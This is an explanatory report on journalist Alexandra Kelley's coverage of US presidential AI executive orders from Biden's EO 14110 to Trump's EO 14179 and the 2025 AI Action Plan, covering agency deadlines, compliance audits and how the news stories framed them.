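# Alexandra Kelley's reporting on presidential AI executive orders from Biden to Trump

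## Who is Alexandra Kelley, and which presidential actions did she cover?

Alexandra Kelley is a Washington journalist who covers emerging technology for Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication on US federal government technology. She was on that beat when AI policy changed between the Biden and Trump administrations. Both presidents set AI policy through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after his inauguration, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. That order called for an AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. Much of Kelley's AI reporting covers how agencies responded to such orders.

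### Career and beat

Nextgov/FCW lists Kelley as a staff correspondent. She came from The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, where she wrote breaking news about Big Tech, the economy and the coronavirus pandemic. She has also worked at Market News International, a financial news service, and graduated from Kenyon College in 2017 with a degree in English, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's profile *Alexandra Kelley*. The foundation, which is German and close to the Green party, made her a Transatlantic Media Fellow. Each year it sponsors a few American and European journalists to cross the Atlantic and independently research stories on subjects including technology and digital policy.

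The same profile lists her subjects as AI, cybersecurity, data privacy and quantum information science. She now writes mostly about AI, and thirteen of the twenty stories at the top of her Nextgov/FCW archive in autumn 2026 are labelled "Artificial Intelligence". These cover topics such as a dispute among senators over safety-testing language in a bill, and a court ruling against the Pentagon's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Other stories cover quantum-safe security, biotechnology and the week's technology bills, a round-up she often writes with her colleague Edward Graham. Nearly all the stories start from an institution's action, such as a letter, a memo or a vote.

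She has also covered cuts at federal agencies. Her archive at GovExec, Nextgov/FCW's parent company, includes a story with two colleagues on the firing of 168 employees at the National Science Foundation, and another on planned cuts at the government's main cybersecurity agency. Both are relevant to AI policy because agencies need staff to carry out executive orders.

### Who reads Nextgov/FCW

Nextgov/FCW combines two older titles. Careers in Government, a recruitment site, describes Nextgov as a resource for "federal technology decision makers" from Government Executive Media Group (GovExec). FCW, formerly Federal Computer Week, belonged to a rival publisher, 1105 Media. It appears to have moved to GovExec around 2021, based on a former editor's career record at the National Academy of Public Administration. A GovExec recruitment notice describes the company's audience as government leaders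 and civil servants "at all levels", along with the partners that support them. Nextgov/FCW's mission statement, reproduced by the conference organiser Alpha Events, also lists procurement and "the legislation and policy that shape the federal space" among its subjects. These are the publisher's own descriptions rather than survey data about readers, but they fit the stories.

Such readers had a practical reason to follow Biden's order closely. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024) counts more than 100 specific actions assigned to over 50 federal entities. Many of those offices were already short of staff and money, as Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) reported that January. One office's deadline could also start another's. For example, according to Axios' *What the AI EO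 could mean for government work* (2024), the White House budget office had to issue guidance on AI by 28 March 2024, and 60 days later every agency covered had to have a chief AI officer and a governance board. Someone in an agency's technology office needs to know whether an order like this names the agency and what is due when, while a contractor looks for signs of what agencies will soon need to buy.

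Like journalists, the advocacy group Public Citizen and the law firm Akin met that demand. Public Citizen's *EO on AI* lays out the order as a spreadsheet, with columns for the lead agency and the deadline in days. Akin's *Timeline* (2023) is a calendar for the firm's clients.

### Which stories are hers

GovExec also runs Government Executive, for federal managers; Defense One, on defence and national security; and Route Fifty, on state and local government. All three reprint Nextgov/FCW stories that suit their readers. Defense One reprinted Kelley's report on a federal task force that tests AI models for national-security risks, and Route Fifty reprinted her stories on the fight over state AI laws.

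Headlines can change when another site reprints a story. When the Pentagon cut the staff of a technical archive to 40 people, GovExec ran Kelley's story as "Defense tech office cuts staff down to 40", and Defense One ran what looks like the same story as "Pentagon slashes staff of R&D repository by nearly 80%". An editor at another site may have written a reprint's headline, so it is weak evidence of how Kelley framed the story, meaning which aim, risk or conflict she chose to present as its main subject.

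Bylines are a bigger difficulty because some reprints show none. Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) quotes experts who spoke to Nextgov/FCW, so its origin is clear enough, but it has no visible author. Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025) and *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) have no visible author either. All three fit Kelley's beat, but that isn't enough to establish that she wrote them.

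But Kelley's colleagues cover the same subject. Defense One credits Natalie Alms, another Nextgov/FCW reporter, with "Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order", a story on the 2024 Republican platform, and Route Fifty credits her with a story on Trump's July 2025 order against "woke" AI in government. It is therefore safest to call a story Kelley's only where a byline or one of her author archives confirms it, and otherwise to call it a Nextgov/FCW report. Defense One's *Agencies get marching orders as White House issues AI-safety directive* (2023), on the launch of Biden's order, fits neither description because it has no visible byline and nothing in it points to Nextgov/FCW.

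The rule probably leaves out stories Kelley wrote. Guessing would be worse, since it could credit her with a colleague's choices.

### How an executive order works

An executive order rests on the president's authority over the executive branch, and Congress does not vote on it. Fortune (2023) described Biden's order as a presidential directive that the government can enforce as law. The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), opens with "By the authority vested in me as President". The president then assigns tasks to named offices, usually with a deadline in days for each.

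Most deadlines in Biden's order were counted from its signing on 30 October 2023, and Akin found deadlines of between 30 and 365 days. The 90-day deadline fell on 28 January 2024, the 180-day deadline on 27 April, and the 270-day deadline on 26 July. The first two dates fell on a weekend, which is presumably why the White House announced progress on the following Mondays.

Agencies report back before any such announcement. On 29 January 2024 Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, convened the White House AI Council, made up of senior officials from across the departments. The agencies told the White House that they had completed every 90-day task, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024). The White House published another progress report in April, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces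 Key AI Actions 180 Days* (2024). In July the administration said agencies had met all their deadlines for the 26th, according to Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024). By the anniversary, agencies had completed more than one hundred actions, all on schedule, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024).

Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, welcomed this openness and contrasted it with the opacity around earlier AI orders. But the administration was assessing its own work. A news story that relays such an announcement repeats an interested party's claim, which still needs independent verification.

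A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order just by signing another. As the law-firm alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) explains, Trump revoked Biden's AI order by including it in a list of Biden's orders attached to his own order, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The list contained nearly 80 orders, according to the Nextgov/FCW report in Route Fifty. A new president can also leave a predecessor's orders in force, as Biden did with the AI orders from Trump's first term.

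Undoing the work agencies have already done is slower than repealing an order. In July 2024 Axios predicted that a Trump administration would find Biden's order much harder to repeal if agencies had finished most of their tasks. The repeal turned out to be easy, but the prediction was closer to right about the finished work. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that completed reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them (*Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*). Trump's next order required his advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

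### The offices that carry out AI policy

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that tell agencies how they may use and buy AI. These memoranda often turn a president's policy into rules that federal technology offices must follow. Trump's January 2025 order gave OMB 60 days to revise two from the Biden years, M-24-10 on the use of AI and M-24-18 on its purchase.

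The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), also in the White House, advises on and coordinates science policy. Its director, Michael Kratsios, was one of the AI Action Plan's three authors, according to *Trump's Plan for AI* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The others were David Sacks, then Trump's special advisor for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting national security adviser.

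Biden's order required developers of the most powerful AI models to send their safety test results to the Commerce Department. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. Biden also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that writes technical standards, for standards on red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. In November 2023, Commerce established the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

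The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) looks after critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Biden told it to apply NIST's standards to that infrastructure and set up an AI Safety and Security Board. DHS also collected other agencies' assessments of AI risks, and nine had submitted theirs by late January 2024, according to the Nextgov/FCW report in Government Executive.

### Chronology, October 2023 to July 2025

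The dates in this table are those of the events. Kelley's archives list her stories newest first, without dates.

| Date | Event | Confirmed Kelley story | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | None confirmed | – |
| 29 January 2024 | White House announces that agencies have met the 90-day deadlines | None confirmed | – |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly adopts a US-led resolution on AI | "UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'" | Defense One |
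| 28 March 2024 | OMB issues its guidance on agencies' use of AI | None confirmed | – |
| 29 April 2024 | White House announces progress at 180 days | None confirmed | – |
| Mid-2024 | DHS publishes a report on AI and chemical and biological threats | "DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats" | Defense One |
| July 2024 | Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's order | None confirmed; Natalie Alms covered it | Defense One |
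| 26 July 2024 | White House announces that agencies have met the 270-day deadlines | None confirmed | – |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden signs a national-security memorandum on AI | "Memo on AI's national-security implications heads for Biden's desk", from before the signing | Defense One |
| 30 October 2024 | White House reports more than one hundred actions complete | None confirmed | – |
| November 2024 | DHS issues guidance on AI in critical infrastructure | "DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure" | GovExec |
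| November 2024 | NIST sets up a task force on AI and national security | "NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security" | Defense One |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | None confirmed | – |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 | None confirmed | – |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate strikes a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill | "Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium" | Route Fifty |
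| 23 July 2025 | White House releases the AI Action Plan | A later story on House Democrats' questions about staffing for the plan | GovExec |

Kelley may still have covered the events marked "None confirmed", because the sister sites' archives hold only what their editors chose to reprint. A defence site had more reason to reprint a story about chemical weapons than one about a White House progress report. That selection probably explains part of why her confirmed stories in the table are mostly about what agencies produced and none are about the signings.

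Kelley also reported on a later Trump order aimed at "cumbersome" state AI laws, part of a long argument over preemption, where federal law overrides state law. In June 2026, Trump signed another order, on AI and cybersecurity, which did not require companies to share information about their newest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

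## How did she report Biden's order and the agencies' progress toward its deadlines?

Executive Order 14110 takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register, most of which assign work to agencies. MeriTalk, another publication on federal technology, counted nearly 150 actions, more than the Congressional Research Service did, probably because the service grouped some smaller tasks together. Agencies could often meet a deadline with a draft, a proposal or a report, so the wording of each task matters when judging news stories about the order.

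### What the order required

Section 4.2 was the strictest provision for companies. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control through deception.

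Those abilities are hard to measure in a model that doesn't exist yet. The order also set a provisional threshold in computing power. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days. Commerce could later replace these thresholds with its own.

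A company's report had to cover its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and the results of its red-teaming. According to the Congressional Research Service, the legal basis was most likely Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to provide information. The section did not require a model to pass a test before release.

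NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, which would set the standard for companies' tests. Companies were due to start reporting six months before that deadline. Until the guidelines were ready, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication.

The order also gave OMB 150 days to tell agencies how to manage their use of AI. For systems that affected people's rights or safety, OMB had to set minimum practices, such as checking data quality, telling people that AI was involved and letting them ask a human to reconsider an adverse decision. The order discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright and told them to limit access to particular services based on each service's risk.

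### The launch and the first 90 days

No confirmed Kelley story covers the signing. Defense One's unsigned report on the launch relied on a fact sheet that the White House gave reporters before it unveiled the order. The report included two outside reactions, both of which fit the order's text well. Gary Marcus, a neuroscientist and AI entrepreneur who favours stricter regulation, objected that companies "only have to share results of internal testing". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, praised the order for giving industry a clear course but warned that red-teaming and the detection of AI-generated content were still research problems without simple solutions. If that was right, NIST could publish its guidelines on time without solving the technical problem.

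The Nextgov/FCW report on the 90-day mark, also unsigned, ran in Government Executive on or soon after 29 January 2024. The headline attributes the news to the White House, but the first sentence uses "confirmed", a strong verb for a self-assessment, to report the White House's statement that it had met its benchmarks.

Nextgov/FCW reported that the completed work included the new reporting requirement for AI developers, a proposed rule on cloud companies' foreign customers and risk assessments by nine agencies. The National Science Foundation had launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to AI tools and data, and the government's personnel office had begun a hiring drive. Agencies also did some work ahead of schedule. The science foundation launched its Regional Innovation Engines, the Energy Department set up an office for AI and other emerging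 technologies, and OMB asked for public comment on AI and privacy assessments, a task that wasn't due until the 180-day mark.

Two of Kelley's descriptions were inaccurate. She wrote that the nine agencies had assessed "their uses of AI systems", but the order asked for assessments of AI in critical infrastructure, most of which the agencies don't own. She also wrote that Commerce's proposed rule would "request" information from cloud companies, but the order called for regulations that require it. Commerce only had to propose the rule, so it could meet the deadline before any cloud company had reported a customer.

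Nextgov/FCW got its own comments from two people outside government. Marci Harris, who runs the POPVOX Foundation, praised the executive branch for a "proactive, agile response". Miriam Vogel of EqualAI, a group that works against bias in AI, said it was a myth that the field was unregulated, since civil rights and privacy laws already applied. Neither addressed whether the agencies had finished their tasks.

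MeriTalk also based its story that day on the White House's fact sheet, but it quoted a sceptic, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and government technology. At a hearing in December, she had said she doubted agencies would keep to the timetable and called their track record "pretty useless". The only other outsider MeriTalk quoted was enthusiastic. He was an executive at GDIT, a contractor that was helping agencies with the same risk assessments.

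### The later deadlines

At 180 days the administration again reported complete success, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024). The results included frameworks on dangerous biological materials and software, and a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board to advise DHS, according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 6 month mark* (2024). Nextgov/FCW's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024), which has no visible byline, covered only two DHS documents, the report on chemical, biological and nuclear threats and a set of guidelines for critical infrastructure. The guidelines distinguished attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install those systems. The article quoted two officials, including the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, both from press releases.

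There is also no confirmed Kelley story on the 270-day or one-year announcements. Axios reported that by 26 July 2024, NIST had published frameworks for managing the risks of generative AI, and the AI Safety Institute had released for public comment its guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The order had told NIST to "establish" guidelines by that date, and a document out for comment is normally a draft, but the White House counted all the July deadlines as met. It also announced that Apple had joined 15 other AI companies in signing voluntary commitments, according to MeriTalk. Those commitments predated the order.

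The order's tasks were spread widely across government. By its first anniversary, the Department of Veterans Affairs had held competitions for AI tools, and the attorney general had sent the president a report on AI in criminal justice, according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024).

### The chemical and biological report

Kelley's best-documented story on the order concerns one of its 180-day tasks. DHS had until 27 April 2024 to evaluate how AI could help develop, produce or counter chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department had to consult AI laboratories, academics and outside evaluators. It then had to send the president a report assessing which types of model posed a risk and recommending ways to regulate or oversee them, including safety evaluations.

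DHS delivered the report in April, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024), and announced it on Monday, April 29. The department published only a fact sheet at the time, as Kelley explained two months later, although an unsigned Nextgov/FCW story in April said it had "released" the report. DHS made the full report public in June. Defense One's archive credits Kelley with the story about it, which her own site, Nextgov/FCW, published as *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024).

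Kelley opened with the danger that AI could help malicious actors develop weapons of mass destruction. She then explained that publicly available AI tools could make it easier to learn how to design, produce and deliver a chemical or biological weapon. An attacker would still need a laboratory, which is a serious obstacle, but "cloud labs" that customers operate remotely might let someone make components, perhaps anonymously. She also covered uses of AI against such threats, including disease surveillance and diagnostics.

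Most of the recommendations in her story are for further guidance. DHS wanted more oversight of access to remote labs, and rules of thumb for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of the public material that developers use to train language models. It recommended guidance on AI tools for biological design, including "granular release practices" for their source code, and protection for people who report vulnerabilities. It also wanted regulators to agree on how to manage AI in chemical and biological research.

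Kelley reported that the findings "are not enforceable mandates" and asked DHS what would happen next. A spokesperson replied that the responsible office would "explore how to operationalize" the recommendations through existing coordination groups. DHS completed its task when the report reached the president, but the risk would fall only if agencies, laboratories and developers acted on it. Her story shows this difference between completing a task and reducing the risk, which the 90-day report did not do for most of the tasks it listed. The story is weaker for quoting only DHS, because readers can't tell whether biosecurity experts outside the department agreed with the analysis.

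### Infrastructure, national security and testing

Kelley's other confirmed stories from late 2024 are less closely tied to the order's deadlines. One, which Defense One also ran, covered DHS's November guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. The order had required infrastructure guidelines within 180 days, and DHS had issued those in April. The order had also required DHS to create the safety and security board that helped develop the November guidance, but the order's infrastructure section did not separately require that guidance.

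Under the same section, White House officials had 240 days from the completion of the April guidelines to coordinate agencies' work on steps to make them mandatory, in whole or in part. Counting from 29 April, that period ended on 25 December 2024, less than four weeks before Trump revoked the order.

The order required White House officials to send Biden a proposed national security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. Kelley reported that the memorandum was on its way to his desk and would probably propose rules against using AI in certain scenarios. Biden signed it on 24 October. The deadline applied only to the proposal, so the October signing doesn't show that officials were late.

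She reported on NIST's Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, which brought in experts from across government to test AI models. The order's section on safety and security did not call for the task force, but it directed NIST to start work on ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the Energy Department to build testing tools. The task force served the same aim.

### How well the official account holds up

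Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checked the January announcement against public evidence beyond the White House's fact sheet, such as agency announcements and independent reporting, up to 8 February 2024. Of the 21 requirements due by the 90-day mark that the White House called complete, the Stanford researchers verified 11 as fully implemented, judged eight to be in progress and could not confirm the other two.

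Stanford reported this as a 90 percent success rate, which counts requirements in progress as well as finished ones. Counting only the finished ones gives 11 out of 21, or 52 percent, which is the better figure to compare with the White House's claim that everything was complete. Still, the researchers could count only what was public. DHS had security reasons to withhold the infrastructure risk assessments, and Commerce gave no details of what AI developers had told it, so Stanford marked that reporting duty as in progress. Apart from the fact sheet, the researchers also found no specific information about a working group that the Transportation Department had supposedly set up, and it is harder to see a security reason for that.

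The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had better access because it could read agencies' documents and interview officials. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it selected. The auditors chose management and hiring requirements that were due by the end of March 2024 and had clear deliverables, which left out the reports from AI developers, the red-teaming guidelines and the DHS work on weapons. Some of the 13 were also easy to satisfy. For example, a funding board had to consider giving priority to AI projects, and the personnel office had to consider a type of appointment.

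GAO counted one of the 13 as fully implemented even though it was finished five months late. The order gave the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, 90 days to "develop and issue" a framework for FedRAMP, the programme that checks whether cloud services are secure enough for agencies. The framework would give AI chat tools, coding assistants and image generators priority for review. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the programme had a version of FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024) marked "draft" and "pre-decisional". The final framework came out on 27 June, after more than 200 public comments, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). GAO assessed the position as of June, but the White House had already declared all the 90-day work complete in January.

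Nextgov/FCW covered the finished framework in *FedRAMP unveils new framework for prioritizing emerging tech* (2024), whose author is not confirmed. Its report on the audit ran in Government Executive as *Agencies have met all AI mandates for management and talent, watchdog says*, also without a visible byline. The headline is too broad, since GAO had examined only a selection of the mandates. The text does give the number 13 and the March cut-off, but it leaves out the delay to the FedRAMP framework and repeats the White House's January claim. It also offers some evidence of results, reporting that OMB officials told the auditors the government had hired more than 150 people into AI and related roles since Biden signed the order.

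Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) examined 266 agencies in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, the most detailed test of what agencies did after a deadline. They used public information up to 20 October 2024 and interviewed some chief AI officers. Each agency had to appoint such an officer and publish a plan for complying with OMB's guidance. Of 35 large agencies, 30 had published a plan or a statement on whether they used AI. Under a comparable requirement from Trump's first term, only five of 40 agencies had published plans. Mace's low opinion of agencies' record therefore had some basis, but they did much better under Biden's order.

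However, five of the 24 largest departments and agencies posted their plans after the September deadline, all within weeks. OMB's guidance set that deadline, so these delays don't directly contradict the White House's claim about the order's own deadlines.

Wang and colleagues also found that 89 percent of publicly named chief AI officers already had another senior job, often as chief information officer. This was a quick way to meet the deadline, but it left unclear how much time they would have for AI. Of the 42 agencies that filed compliance plans, 25 reported writing internal guidance on generative AI. Only 14 mentioned setting up safeguards and oversight, and nine explained how those would work. About two-thirds of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for AI money in the 2025 budget, though budget uncertainty may partly explain that. Excluding the Defense Department, those that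 did ask requested an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office.

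## How did she report the revocation, Trump's order and the AI Action Plan?

Only one same-day story by Kelley about a major presidential action on AI between January and July 2025 can be confirmed in GovExec's archives. It covers the three executive orders that Trump signed alongside the AI Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW also covered the revocation of Biden's order, Trump's Executive Order 14179 and the release of the plan, but those stories have no visible byline.

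Kelley or a colleague could have written the two January stories. Washington Technology, a GovExec site for government contractors, also reprinted the revocation story without naming an author. Kelley's archive at Route Fifty doesn't appear to go back to January 2025. Her Government Executive archive does, and it lists neither story, but that shows only that the site didn't reprint them under her name. Natalie Alms is at least as plausible an author because she covers federal technology policy and had written about the Republican promise to repeal the order.

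### The revocation

Nextgov/FCW's report in Route Fifty opened by noting that the repeal came just hours after the inauguration. It then explained that the move was predictable, because the 2024 Republican platform had called Biden's order "dangerous" and said it imposed "radical leftwing ideas" on AI.

Nextgov/FCW listed the use of the Defense Production Act among the "controversial aspects" of Biden's order, but did not explain the controversy or name anyone who objected. Biden had used the act to make companies report on their models, without a new vote in Congress.

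The second half of the story was more favorable to Biden's order. It cited the Stanford research on agencies' compliance, noted that agencies had appointed chief AI officers, and ended by quoting Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked in Biden's OSTP. He said of OMB's guidance on agencies' use of AI, "If it is taken down, we will have no protections at all."

He was the only person quoted, and he had made the comment to Nextgov/FCW before the revocation. Trump did not withdraw the OMB memo that day. Revoking the order removed the instruction to write the guidance, but the guidance stayed in place until OMB replaced it. A reader could easily have mistaken his conditional warning for a description of what had just happened.

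The administration explained its reasons more fully three days later, in a fact sheet released with Executive Order 14179. It objected to "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies that develop and deploy AI, arguing that these would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. The order also called for AI systems to be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Some companies shared the concern about regulation. Industry had been asking the government to focus on specific risks and to work out how existing laws applied to AI, according to Axios' *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders* (2025).

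KSL's *Trump signs executive order on developing artificial intelligence 'free from ideological bias'* pointed out that Trump's order did not name the policies that were holding AI back. The strictest duty in Biden's order applied only to developers of the most powerful models and did not require them to pass a test, so its direct cost to most companies was probably small.

The main immediate change was that developers no longer had to share their safety-test results with the government. Axios' *Trump rolls back Biden AI executive order* (2025) reported this change and noted that agencies had already carried out much of the rest of the order. The law firm Mintz (2025) counted more than 60 existing studies, reports, guidance documents and agency councils, and called the repeal partly symbolic. The future of these documents and councils was uncertain until Trump's next order.

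Nextgov/FCW mentioned both the developers' reports and the agencies' work, but did not tell readers that the reports had stopped and the work had not. That was probably the most useful distinction that day for someone in an agency's technology office.

### What Executive Order 14179 did

Trump's order of 23 January was short and set three tasks in motion.

The first was an immediate review of every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order, according to the text in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Trump assigned it to his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser, who had to work with agency heads. If an action conflicted with the new policy of maintaining American "global AI dominance", the agency responsible had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing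 so.

OMB had 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise its memos M-24-10 and M-24-18. The same three advisers had 180 days, until 22 July, to submit an action plan to the president, with help from OMB, the economic and domestic policy advisers and other agency heads.

Nextgov/FCW's report in Route Fifty quoted the order's wording, under which agencies would act "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law" on Biden-era actions that didn't fit the new policy. Readers could see from this that agencies had some discretion and still had to follow the legal steps for changing a regulation. KSL overstated the order when it reported that any such action "must be suspended".

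The story opened with the action plan, covered all three tasks and gave the numbers of the two OMB memos. It also compared the order with one from Trump's first term, which, unlike the new one, had mentioned civil rights and civil liberties. Nik Marda, who had worked at OSTP under Biden, called the new order "an attempt to strip all the civil rights protections" from the government's own use of AI. Marda added that a bipartisan law required OMB's guidance and named civil rights as one of its objectives.

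Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation described the order as a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy. He also said that agencies had already frozen work begun under Biden's policies, which suggests that the revocation had practical effects before any formal review. This was useful reporting, but the story presented his comments as one of the "initial industry reactions", and Americans for Responsible Innovation is an AI safety advocacy group, according to the headline of a later story in Kelley's Nextgov/FCW archive. The story therefore quoted no company, although the administration's case rested on the burden on companies. It also quoted no official directly and relied on the order and the fact sheet for the administration's side.

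### The OMB memos of April 2025

OMB missed its deadline by at least a week. It issued the two replacements in April, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. No story on them appears under Kelley's name in the GovExec archives.

The administration presented the memos as a fundamental change. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) promised a "forward-leaning, pro-innovation" mindset but also claimed that M-25-21 kept strong protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

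Much of the Biden-era structure survived. M-25-21 kept the chief AI officers and still requires minimum safeguards, such as testing before use and human oversight, for systems with serious effects on people's rights or safety. OMB merged Biden's separate categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact AI", and dropped the specific duty to assess a system's effects on equity and to reduce algorithmic discrimination.

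So agencies kept some of their guardrails, though Venkatasubramanian had feared they might lose them all. Marda's prediction was also too sweeping, but Marda had warned about changes like the loss of the discrimination duty.

### Public comment and the plan

In February 2025 OSTP asked the public what the action plan should contain. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) had already set the direction by describing the plan as a way to stop burdensome requirements from hindering private innovation. The *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates networking and information technology research, let anyone submit up to 15 pages by 15 March. NITRD later published 10,068 responses on its website. The archives contain no confirmed Kelley story on the request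 or the responses.

The White House released the plan on 23 July, one day after the 180-day deadline. That deadline was for submitting the plan to the president, so the advisers may still have met it.

The 23-page plan has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. It contains more than 90 federal policy actions, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology executives. Many would remove or loosen rules, but Crossan, Franco and colleagues (2025), in *America's AI Action Plan*, note that it also supports standards, security measures and restrictions in some areas, including stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced AI computing power. The summary in the AGORA database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) also lists research on how AI systems work, national-security assessments and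 biosecurity measures.

These actions are recommendations that do not bind companies or change any law. An agency needs an order, a rule, a contract or a budget to put each one into effect. Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, a newsletter post by Dean Ball, who helped draft the plan, describes steps that agencies can take over one to three years with existing money and legal powers. Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, gave a shorter period of six months to a year, according to CBS News. Unlike Biden's order, the plan did not give each action a deadline in days, so reporters had fewer fixed dates for checking progress.

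Trump gave parts of the plan more force the same day by signing three executive orders:

- **Data centres.** Executive Order 14318 aims to speed up federal permits for data centres and related infrastructure. It revoked Biden's Executive Order 14141, signed on 14 January 2025, according to Akin's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025). The new order nevertheless kept its predecessor's emphasis on faster permits and leasing federal land, as Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025) observed.
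- **Exports.** Another order promotes sales of American AI technology abroad, with the Commerce Department running an export programme.
- **"Woke AI".** Executive Order 14319 concerns the large language models that the government buys. It commits the government not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", but advises hesitation about regulating how models work in the private market.

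### Two stories on 23 July

Nextgov/FCW's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025) led with the administration's aim of helping AI "succeed and thrive", mainly by removing regulatory and bureaucratic barriers. Its author is unconfirmed. The story helped federal readers by naming the offices that would have to act. OSTP would ask businesses which federal regulations were holding them back, and OMB would look at whether states' AI rules should affect their federal grants. NIST would revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion and to misinformation.

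The story named all three pillars but detailed only actions from the innovation pillar. It left out the export controls, biosecurity measures and national-security assessments, so the plan looked more purely deregulatory than it was. The story also omitted climate change from the list of subjects that NIST would remove. *Trump AI action plan details race with China*, in the rival federal technology publication FedScoop, included it.

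Nextgov/FCW quoted Kratsios and David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto adviser, from a press call. Kratsios said the government would contract only with vendors whose models produced unbiased content. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, replied that the government can choose what it buys but cannot stop developers from offering other services to other customers. Nextgov/FCW was fair to both Walsh and the plan in also reporting that Walsh welcomed the plan's support for open models, which outside developers can download and build on.

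The other critic, Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen, spoke on Tuesday, before the plan came out, and her quotation shows that she was relying on press reports. She correctly expected action on data centres and "woke AI", but also expected an executive order against state AI regulation, and none of the three orders Trump signed on Wednesday targeted such regulation. A comment from someone who had read the plan would have been stronger evidence.

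Nextgov/FCW didn't address contractors' more practical question of how anyone would decide whether a model was biased. FedScoop reported that the White House expected the General Services Administration to write contract language on truthfulness, and a senior official told reporters that diversity, equity and inclusion was the "main" target. In FedScoop's *Vetting of ideological bias in AI models in new Trump plan*, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics said such purchasing rules could put "significant downstream pressure" on product design, especially at smaller firms that depend on government customers. If he is right, a rule limited to federal purchases could change what other customers get, even without the direct ban on other services that Walsh objected to.

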